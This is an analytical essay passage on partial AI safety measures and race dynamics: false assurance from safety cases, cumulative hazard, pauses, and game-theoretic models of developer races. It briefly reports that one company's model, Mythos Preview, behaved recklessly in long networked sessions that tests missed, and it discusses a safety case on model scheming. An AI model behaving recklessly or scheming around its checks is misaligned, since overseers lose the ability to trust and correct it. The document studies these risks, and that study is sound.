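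The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes also objected that if a single superintelligence ends up dominating the world, the outcome depends on whether it is aligned. Nielsen replies that alignment is still only part of the goal and that the market is likely to supply it. He would put more effort into governance, a pause or slowdown, and defences outside the AI companies. Many of these are also partial measures, so his argument supports choosing different partial measures rather than giving up on them.

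Researchers can choose between projects by comparing how much each improves safety with how much it improves general capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends reporting both. For example, making a model more accurate advances its general capabilities, so researchers who want truthful AI would do better to work on honesty or calibration (matching a model's confidence to how often it is right). This answers only part of Nielsen's objection, since a method that adds no capabilities can still make a product easier to sell. The objection applies less to work on detecting dangerous behaviour or preventing theft if that work does little for sales.

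Safety research could also raise the risk by slowing cautious companies. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that these companies may adopt outside safety research, while reckless ones reject it and gain ground. This argument applies only to methods with a substantial alignment tax, whereas Nielsen's applies to methods that help a product succeed. A single method is therefore unlikely to raise the risk in both ways at the same company at once.

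### False assurance

People respond to how safe a system seems, so a misleading safety label can do harm even if the measure behind it does some good. Suppose a measure cuts the risk per deployment by 10%, but customers think it cuts the risk by half and so deploy the system twice as often. The expected harm rises by 80%.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that people mistake better performance for greater safety. A system that recognises objects more reliably makes fewer errors but may also make surveillance more effective. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, can also mislead if its claim is too broad. The headline claim of Google DeepMind's safety case for one of its models was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026)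 found that the reasoning covered only harm through scheming, in one internal setting. Someone who relied on the headline might use the model in a setting that the argument didn't cover. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other dangers.

Tests can mislead developers too. Anthropic's regular tests did not reproduce long sessions on networked computers well, so they did not show how serious Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour could be, and the company was unaware of the level of risk when it first let its staff use the model. Anthropic's later *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and admits errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. A customer who reads that has less reason to relax than one who hears only that the model is the best-aligned so far.

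### The cost of refusing

Refusing to adopt partial measures lowers the risk only if it leads developers to slow down or stop. If they continue anyway, the world faces the same systems with less protection. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three companies that carries a 75% risk of catastrophe when each spends 5% of its computing power on safety. A rule that raises this share to 25% for every company lowers the risk to 53.6%. The numbers are illustrative, and the remaining risk is terrible, but refusing the rule because it is only partial would leave the risk more than 21 percentage points higher.

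If a measure is too weak, strengthening it may be better than dropping it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular field. Weak regulation can backfire in this model, but suitable standards for both companies can make the AI safer and improve its performance compared with no regulation. Both companies can also be better off, because the rules commit each to doing its part.

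Withholding safeguards in the hope of an early warning would be a much harsher gamble. The failure that served as the warning would, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's definition, kill at least 10,000 people, and governments might still let development continue.

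## Whether a reduced risk still accumulates over time

A safeguard can work exactly as intended, with no side effects, and still only postpone a catastrophe. If some danger remains every year, the cumulative probability of catastrophe keeps rising. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives a 63% probability of catastrophe within a century. Halving the hazard lowers this to 39%, but the probability still reaches 63% after two centuries.

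| Constant yearly hazard | Within 100 years | Within 200 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 86% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 63% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Postponing a catastrophe is valuable in itself. Halving a 1% annual hazard doubles the average wait from 100 years to 200, and many people would live full lives in the extra century. But a limit on the yearly or monthly hazard does not limit the total risk over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk from each leading company at, for example, 1% a month. If three companies stayed at that cap for 30 months, the accumulated hazard would be 0.9 and the probability of catastrophe would be 59%.

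### When the total stays finite

If the hazard keeps falling, catastrophe may never happen. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year for the first decade, 0.5% a year for the second, and continues to halve every decade. The accumulated hazard is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ... = 0.2, so the probability of never suffering the catastrophe is exp(−0.2), or about 82%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the general condition: long-run survival has a positive probability only if the total accumulated hazard is finite. The hazard must fall towards zero, and it must do so fast enough. Compare two hazards that both start at 1% a year, where *t* is the number of years from now:

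- A hazard of 1/(*t* + 10)² adds up to 0.1 over all future time, which leaves a 90% chance of never suffering the catastrophe.
- A hazard of 0.1/(*t* + 10) also falls towards zero, but its total grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain in the end. It may take a very long time, since humanity would still have a 63% chance of surviving the first thousand years.

A fixed risk of one in a million per year also fails the condition, because the hazard never falls further, but it would add only 0.01% to the risk over a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, is below one in 870,000 per year. Almost everyone would be satisfied with a framework that kept the annual risk from AI at one in a million, even though it would fail on an infinite timescale.

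### State risk and step risk

Whether a risk accumulates over time depends on where it comes from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which come from being in a certain state, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk, because the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them, the more likely one is to hit. A step risk generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, because much of the danger may lie in creating the first superintelligence.

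AI also involves state risk, since every month a dangerous model runs gives it another chance to escape control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers take ten steps towards superintelligence. Each step adds 0.02 to the accumulated hazard, and each year spent on the way adds 0.005. At one step a year, the total is 0.25 and the probability of catastrophe is 22%. At one step every four years, the total is 0.4 and the probability is 33%, unless people use the extra time to reduce these hazards.

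If developers instead stopped for good after five steps, they would avoid half of the step hazard. But if the models kept running for a century, the total hazard would reach 0.6, which means a 45% chance of catastrophe. To avoid this, people would have to switch off the dangerous models as well as stop building stronger ones.

*Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he considers the state risks of a world without advanced AI low compared with the step risk of creating it. This is a big reason he thinks fast progress in computer hardware is undesirable. Someone who expected nuclear war or an engineered pandemic to destroy humanity soon might prefer faster progress.

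### Whether faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress often reduces risk. In their simplest model, the hazard, or yearly risk of catastrophe, depends only on how advanced technology is. If progress stops at a level with any hazard, catastrophe is eventually certain. If safer technology lies ahead, faster progress shortens the time spent in danger. For example, passing through a range of technology levels with a 1% yearly hazard in 25 years instead of 50 lowers the total risk from 39% to 22%.

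Step risk, the chance that a dangerous experiment causes a catastrophe, complicates this. If that chance is fixed for each experiment, performing the experiments earlier doesn't change the total risk. If running several at once makes each more dangerous, faster progress increases the total risk. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive "and may easily be high".

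The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) treats the paper as a general argument against technological pauses and says that risk "is outrun" rather than eliminated by waiting. This goes further than the paper, whose simple model speeds up all technology together, including whatever makes people safer. The 2024 version explains why that matters. Suppose a dangerous technology multiplies the hazard by (1 + *t*)^0.5 while separate safety measures divide it by (1 + *t*)². The total hazard over time is then finite. If developers speed up only the dangerous technology, so that its factor becomes (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total becomes infinite and long-run survival is impossible.

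Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies. A pause on frontier AI that lets medicine, computer security and alignment research advance is very different from the stagnation in their model.

### What a one-off reduction is worth

If a high risk continues century after century, preventing a catastrophe now may only leave humanity to face the next one. The philosopher David Thorstad works out the value of doing so in *High risk, low reward*. He assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value *v*, that each carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that nothing after extinction has value. The expected value of the future is then

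*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* but doesn't affect later centuries:

1. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − *r* to 1 − (1 − *f*)*r*, an increase of *fr*.
2. Survival secures this century's value, *v*, and the expected value of all later ones, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*.
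3. The measure is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, which equals *fv*.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk means the cut saves more percentage points but protects a shorter future. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%, and even removing it entirely is worth only one century. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth less when the risk is higher, at 0.05*v* for a 20% risk and 0.5*v* for a 2% risk.

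A lasting reduction is worth more than a temporary one. Cutting the risk in every century from 20% to 18% adds five-ninths of a century's value, and cutting it to 2% adds 45 centuries' value. A framework that works only while one government or company supports it would provide much less of this benefit.

Thorstad directs the argument at people who think reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than other good causes. On his assumptions, lowering this century's risk by a trillionth may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty. But a century of human life is still worth a great deal, and halving this century's risk would be worth half as much.

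### The time of perils

The result changes if the high risk is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century then secures an expected 1,000 centuries of value, so halving this century's risk is worth 100 centuries. If this century's risk were 2%, halving it would be worth 10 centuries. A higher risk now makes the same fractional cut more valuable, as most people would expect.

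This works only if the "time of perils" is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a 20% daily chance of dying this weekend with the same daily chance for a whole year. It makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but someone facing such a year will almost certainly die whatever they do about one day. His figures for a 10% cut in this century's risk, starting from 20%, show how quickly the value falls (in centuries of human life):

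| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that the perils would end once humanity became wise enough to manage its technology. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this account lacks detail. Uniting with all other countries would give a country with 5% of the world's people twenty times as many people to protect, and China or India less than seven times as many. He thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than this increase could explain. He also points out that if today's technology is dangerous because it is powerful, future technology may be more dangerous.

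As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect them to give up more consumption for safety. Risk would then rise at first and later fall, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. In one illustrative simulation, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today and starts falling in about 25 years, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 65%. In this model, long-run survival is possible only if the benefit of extra consumption declines fast enough.

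Thorstad objects that an earlier version of the argument blamed consumption for the danger, whereas most of the feared risks come from technology. The 2024 model largely answers this objection by letting technology raise the hazard directly. His other objection is harder to answer: the model assumes that policymakers balance consumption against safety as well as possible, but safety benefits the whole world, so each country would rather let others pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. Competition between AI developers is a plausible example of such a failure.

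AI itself might also end the perils, for instance if a single system or authority became able to manage all the other risks. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside. It is probably the best reason to expect a short time of perils from AI, because trustworthy superhuman AIs could find and stop dangerous ones. But many people fear the creation of superhuman AIs most, and an authority with that much control could itself be permanent and oppressive.

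The routes to safety differ in how much risk they leave for later. If alignment succeeds and lasts, most of the risk may lie in a single transition. If humanity instead relies on supervising hostile AIs or halting AI development, the supervision or the halt has to hold every year. A halt with a 2% yearly chance of collapse would have about a 45% chance of collapsing within 30 years, and the race might then resume.

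### What people do with the time they buy

A halt, a slowdown or better protection against theft can buy time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a formula for when this helps. A month's pause lowers the accumulated hazard if

(the fraction of later hazard that a month's learning removes) × (the hazard still ahead)

is greater than the hazard of the existing models during that month.

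The paper applies this to a period that would take 18 months at full speed, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Following the AI Futures Project's judgments, it puts the probability of catastrophe over this period at 75% without a pause. Its formula gives these results for a 12-month pause at the start, if developers then resume at the original pace:

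| What developers learn during the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing about safety | 76% |
| About safety at half the usual rate, with all computing power serving customers | 57% |
| About safety at the usual rate | 40% |
| About safety at roughly twice the usual rate, with computing power moved from capability research | 15% |

A pause of the same length can slightly raise the risk or remove most of it. These results are not forecasts. The paper's usual rate of learning, which removes 8.3% of later hazard per month, was chosen to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to about 40%. If safety research is much less productive than this rate assumes, a pause would reduce the risk much less.

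The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. With learning at the usual rate and existing models still running, a pause that starts after about month 16 does more harm than good, because those models are already very dangerous and little hazard remains ahead for research to reduce. Waiting a little can help if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings become obsolete. In the paper's scenario where research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time for a pause with extra safety research is around month nine.

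The table also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts. If a risk of 0.5% a year remained after that, humanity's chance of surviving both the transition and the following century would be 52% with the most productive pause and 15% without a pause. Both chances would keep falling over longer periods, but the chance with the pause would always be more than three times the chance without it.

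## Whether different payoffs would slow a race

In the earlier example of two developers competing for a market worth 100 units, a fine of 17 units for racing would leave the risk of catastrophe at 30%, because each developer would still do better by racing whatever the other did. With a fine of 19, one developer would race while the other paced, and the risk would be 15%. A fine of 21 would cut it to 5%. So a slightly larger fine can reduce the risk a lot or not at all, depending on the other payoffs. Economists and philosophers have built more detailed models of which changes would slow a race. None of these models measures the payoffs of real developers, but they show what would have to be true for an incentive to work.

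### Rivals, enmity and information

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first AI. Each team badly wants to win because that AI will be so powerful. The teams differ in ability, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

A two-team example shows how this works. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity, and *e* = 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster. Suppose the leader's ability is greater by *d*:

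1. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
2. If the follower cuts its own safety level to just below *s* − *d*, it wins and expects about *s* − *d*.
3. The follower therefore lets the leader win only if *s* is at most *d*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

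Extra teams make the race closer. If abilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is complete, the average lead is one third with two teams, a quarter with three and a sixth with five, and the average risk of disaster is 67%, 75% and 83% respectively. If abilities ranged only from 0 to 0.5, the average leads would be half as large and the risks higher. Armstrong and colleagues likewise find that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

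They also find, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about each other. In the example, two completely hostile teams that know neither their own ability nor their rival's would each choose a safety level of 0.5. The risk is then 50%, compared with an average of 67% when both abilities are public. A leader who can see a rival close behind would certainly lose by taking one precaution too many, while a team that doesn't know who is ahead gives up only some of its chance of winning with each added precaution. EA Forum's *AI race* warns that this finding could do harm if it encouraged secrecy and reduced trust between rival teams.

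The model's weakest assumption is that each team chooses its precautions once and can't react to what the others do, so a team can use information only to decide how many precautions to skip.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and any AGI they build is more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

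Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Their result about fragmentation assumes a fixed pool of resources, but a real newcomer may bring its own investors and chips, which adds resources as well as rivalry.

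### When a larger catastrophe deters nobody

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers would keep racing however bad the possible catastrophe. In Tan's model, two players, such as the United States and China, can each deploy AGI first or let the other do so. In an example with invented numbers, deployment costs 10, and the AGI has an even chance of being aligned. If it is aligned, the first to deploy gains 200 and the other gets nothing. If it is misaligned, each loses 1,000.

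- Deploying first is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = −410.
- Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.5 × 1,000 = −500.

Each player prefers to deploy, even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the loss from a catastrophe is 2,000 instead of 1,000, the two values become −910 and −1,000. Deploying is still better by 90, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether or not the player deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players prefer to deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". When a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, the region runs from 20 to 1,020, and a larger loss widens it.

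A player who believes its own AGI would be safer has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's AGI has only a 40% chance of being aligned, the advantage of deploying first grows from 90 to 190. The advantage would grow further if the player feared a larger catastrophe.

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous AGI if the player waits. If the rival deploys only with probability *q*, waiting is worth −500*q*, and deploying is better only if *q* is above 82%. If the catastrophe's payoff is −2,000, *q* must be above 91%. A larger catastrophe is therefore a stronger deterrent to a player who thinks the rival might also wait.

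Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham and others in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain. He answers that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but find that certainty implausible. They add that a country can influence its opponent's choices, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Tan's result therefore accurately describes two players who have given up on mutual restraint, but it does not show that they had to give up on it.

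Even in Tan's model, different payoffs can stop the race. In the example, either an expected penalty of more than 90 for deploying first or a treaty that gave the second player more than 45% of the prize would be enough. If the prize were 1,000, the expected penalty would have to exceed 490. The penalty for misalignment would have to be twice one player's loss from the catastrophe to make the players as cautious, whatever the prize, as a planner who cares about both of them. Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much money in advance, but a smaller penalty still narrows the suicide region.

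### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can observe and respond to each other. Each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, at a speed between 0 and 1 that it can change at any time. A safety threshold rises at a speed *g*, also between 0 and 1, regardless of what the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate *λ* of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

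The hazard may rise with the distance above the threshold, but the mathematics is simplest if it is constant. Suppose the firms start level at the threshold and discount future profits at rate *r*:

1. If both pace at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) and they face no danger. Each firm's future is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) times its current yearly profit.
2. If both race at speed 1, profits grow at *α* − *β*, but the hazard reduces the value of later profits just as discounting does. Each firm's future is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).
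3. The first value is larger if *λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Both firms therefore prefer joint pacing when the hazard is greater than the profit growth they give up by slowing down together. If *α* is 20% a year, *β* is 10%, *r* is 30% and *g* is one half, the hazard has to exceed 5% a year. If the hazard is 8%, pacing is worth 4 years of current profit and racing is worth about 3.6.

Pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm would gain by changing its own behaviour, and this preference alone does not ensure that. If the rival kept pacing regardless, a firm that raced would get about 4.3 years of profit, more than the 4 it would get by pacing. But the rival can see it speed up and race too, which leaves both with 3.6. When each firm can see the other's capability immediately, this threat is enough to deter racing, and pacing becomes an equilibrium as soon as both firms prefer it.

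Racing may remain an equilibrium as well. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows down to the speed of the threshold, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, but its profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)*α*, or 10% a year. This is twice the cost of slowing down together, because the leader no longer benefits from a slower rival. At a hazard of 8%, slowing down is worthwhile for two firms but not for one. There are three regions:

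| Yearly hazard above the threshold | In general | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% | Between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| Above 10% | Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing |

Faster safety progress lowers both limits. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 2% and 4%. At a hazard of 4.5%, this changes the only equilibrium from racing to pacing. An increase from 0.5 to 0.52 would leave the firms racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as capabilities can.

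A tax that made profits less sensitive to a firm's own capability would also help. If *α* fell to 15%, the limits would be 2.5% and 7.5%. But making a rival's progress less harmful could backfire. If *β* fell to 5%, the lower limit would rise to 7.5%. The firms would then gain more from advancing together, so they would have less reason to slow down together. In Tan's model, by contrast, sharing the prize always weakens the motive to race.

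The firms also have to start in time. If they are level but already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause they earn no extra profit and still face danger. In the example with a hazard of 8%, both would rather keep racing if the pause would last more than about a year.

The model's weakest assumption is the threshold. In the model, safety progresses at a fixed speed without anyone paying for it, everyone knows exactly how much capability is safe, and there is no risk below that level. Real developers would disagree about where the threshold was, and each would have a reason to place it just above its own latest system. But the firms in the model care only about their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to pace themselves.

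### What secrecy does

A company can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone else sees it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the capability is hidden from the rival and affects neither profits nor risk. This lets a firm speed up in secret. By the time the rival notices and begins to race, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close, because neither can go faster than full speed.

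Pacing can survive more secrecy when the hazard is higher. In the numerical example, the longest lag at which pacing remains an equilibrium is about three and a half years at a hazard of 8% and about ten months at 6%, and it falls to zero as the hazard approaches 5%. At 10% or more, pacing remains an equilibrium however long the lag, though racing does too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on models before deployment.

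Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes restraint easier because firms can punish a rival that speeds up. Tan expects both effects at different times. If monitoring shows that a rival is still far from deploying AGI, the leader has time to be careful. If it shows that a rival is about to deploy, the company behind may rush out an unsafe system first. Evaluators would therefore be most useful early, and when companies have agreed how to respond if one of them speeds up.

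### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan quantifies the difference between racing and following a common rule. As in the earlier calculation about pauses, the model covers the takeoff period, which ends when AI outperforms top human experts. Each of three laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research throughout the period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the payoffs of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps the value of its business, and one also wins a prize that makes up half of the industry's total value. A laboratory that arrives a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three when all three are level.

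A slower takeoff gives safety research more time but delays everyone's payoff. Under a common rule, the laboratories accept another month of delay if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.0025, enough to offset the month's discounting. A laboratory that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, so it requires three times that reduction, or 0.0075. The fear of losing the prize raises the requirement by another 0.075. A racing laboratory therefore accepts another month only if the delay lowers the accumulated hazard by about 0.083, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

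Small changes in the contest can therefore have large effects. All these results keep the safety share at 5%:

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three race, but a head start counts half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
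| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three compete, but a head start counts for nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule without a limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are again the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan chose the value of a head start so that racing laboratories would spend 50% on research. The model therefore doesn't explain why companies race at this speed, only how they would respond if their reasons for racing changed.

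The compulsory safety share of 25% lowers the risk under racing from 75.0% to 53.6%. It would lower the risk further if the laboratories did not respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. Under a common rule on speed, the risk is 5.8% with the original safety share and 4.1% with the compulsory one, so the speed rule accounts for most of the reduction.

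More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research yielded 25% more knowledge and the laboratories kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories speed up, so it falls only to 66%, which is partial risk compensation. Gan probably overstates this compensation, because the laboratories in his model don't count revenue from customers during the takeoff. A real company that took all its computing power away from customers would lose the income that pays for its research.

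The prize and the hazard externality also reinforce each other. The probability of catastrophe falls to 12% without the prize contest, and to 33% if laboratories still compete for the prize but each counts all the hazard from its own research. Full liability for that hazard would therefore help a great deal, but it would not replace a limit on speed.

In Gan's model, laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every discovery about capabilities immediately, because none could get ahead by rushing. But real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. Gan also counts only the danger from misaligned AI, leaving out that publishing everything would help people who want to misuse AI.

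### One laboratory's restraint and a voluntary accord

If one laboratory alone adopts the coordinated research share of 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that all three would achieve by adopting the coordinated share. If the first laboratory cuts its share only to 10%, the probability is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

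A fall of 18 percentage points from one company's decision is still large, but by Gan's formulas the company would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize would drop from one in three to about one in a hundred. How its rivals would respond is also uncertain. When all three companies are nearly level, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the value of their businesses and speed up if it is small. Gan's main case lies exactly on the boundary between the two.

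Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that lets each company choose its own speed. In the model, laboratories still have as much to gain from hurrying, so the accord doesn't slow them down. It could lower the risk by increasing safety work. If it raised every laboratory's safety share to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would be the same 53.6%. The model can't show whether the audits would raise the share that far.

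### If the danger is smaller

Gan also repeats the calculation for a race that carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%. A common rule then lowers the probability to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. To accept a month's delay, a racing laboratory requires 6.9 times as much safety in return as the common rule does, down from 33 times. The contest for the prize explains 44% of the difference between racing and a common rule, down from 65%, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two causes. If the probability of catastrophe is below about 12%, the laboratories would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even without a prize.

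These figures illustrate a scenario rather than forecast one, and they depend on how long the takeoff lasts. If it takes less than about 13 months at full speed, the laboratories never choose a research share of 50%, however much a head start is worth. If a head start is worth as much as in the main case, they race as fast as they can.

In the model, as in the calculation about pauses, the danger ends when the takeoff period ends. The assumption here is that people still control the most capable AI and can use it to align its successors. If the same hazard continued afterwards in every case, humanity's chance of survival under a common rule would keep falling but would stay almost four times the chance under racing at 75%.

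### How large a change has to be

Whether a voluntary pledge to slow down could hold depends on the model. Gan thinks it would not, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. But each laboratory in his model chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so none can respond when another speeds up, and he accepts that strategies that change over time could alter the result. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, a pledge could hold without any fine, subsidy or law, because both firms already prefer pacing and each only has to expect the other to pace and to notice any failure to pace. In the lowest region, those expectations are not enough, and a pledge could hold only if the payoffs changed.

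A modest incentive is therefore most likely to have a large effect when companies are already close to preferring restraint and can watch one another. When they are far from preferring it, a modest incentive may do nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Gan's even a partial change, such as halving the value of a head start, removes about a third of the risk. Nobody knows the payoffs well enough to say how close real companies are, so it makes sense to choose measures large enough to work even if they are far away, such as a binding limit on speed, and to add monitoring, which makes smaller measures more effective.

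None of this guarantees safety. Even in Gan's best case, the probability of catastrophe is about 4%. Fudenberg and Koh's firms avoid disaster entirely when they pace from the start, but only because the model assumes that AI below the threshold is perfectly safe. Incentives can keep the firms below that threshold, but somebody still has to find out where it is.

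## How developers and test subjects have responded to incentives

The race models predict what companies would do under assumed payoffs. To find out whether real incentives work, one would look for a sacrifice that a developer would not otherwise have made. Writing an essay in favour of slower progress takes very little sacrifice. A company that delays a new model loses time and perhaps customers, but even a delay proves little if the company needed the time anyway, for example because its chips arrived late.

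Why a company slows down also matters. It may do so because of an accident, a legal requirement or fear for its reputation, or because going slower is profitable. If an accident was the only reason, the company will probably speed up again once people have forgotten it.

### An experimental race

In an experiment, researchers can change one incentive and hold the others fixed. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired them up. Each played a company in a technology race and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round:

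- A safe choice moves the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moves it one and a half.
- If both play safe, each earns 1 unit that round. If both play unsafe, each earns 2. If only one plays unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds, and then has a 20% chance of ending after each further round.
- The company that has gone furthest wins 100 units, worth £2. If the two are level, they split the prize.
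- A winner can suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The probability is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had played unsafe a third of the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk, measured with separate gambles, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups played unsafely almost equally often.

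The rules may partly explain this. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who does the same earns 9 units and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins the whole prize and finishes with 110.4 units, but loses them all if there is a setback. The chance of a setback is only a ninth of the maximum, so the expected payoff is about 103 units in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group, both far more than 59. A penalty that looks severe may change behavior little if people can win the race while facing only a small chance of it.

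Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. People in this group played unsafe more often than people in the other two, but the difference only just reached statistical significance, and it was no longer clear once the analysis accounted for earlier events in each race. The size of the risk therefore probably mattered somewhat, but much less than one might expect.

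The better-known findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. The main regression covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants. When a player was level with their rival and had just played safe, their odds of choosing unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. The association was weaker in the regression the researchers had planned in advance, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

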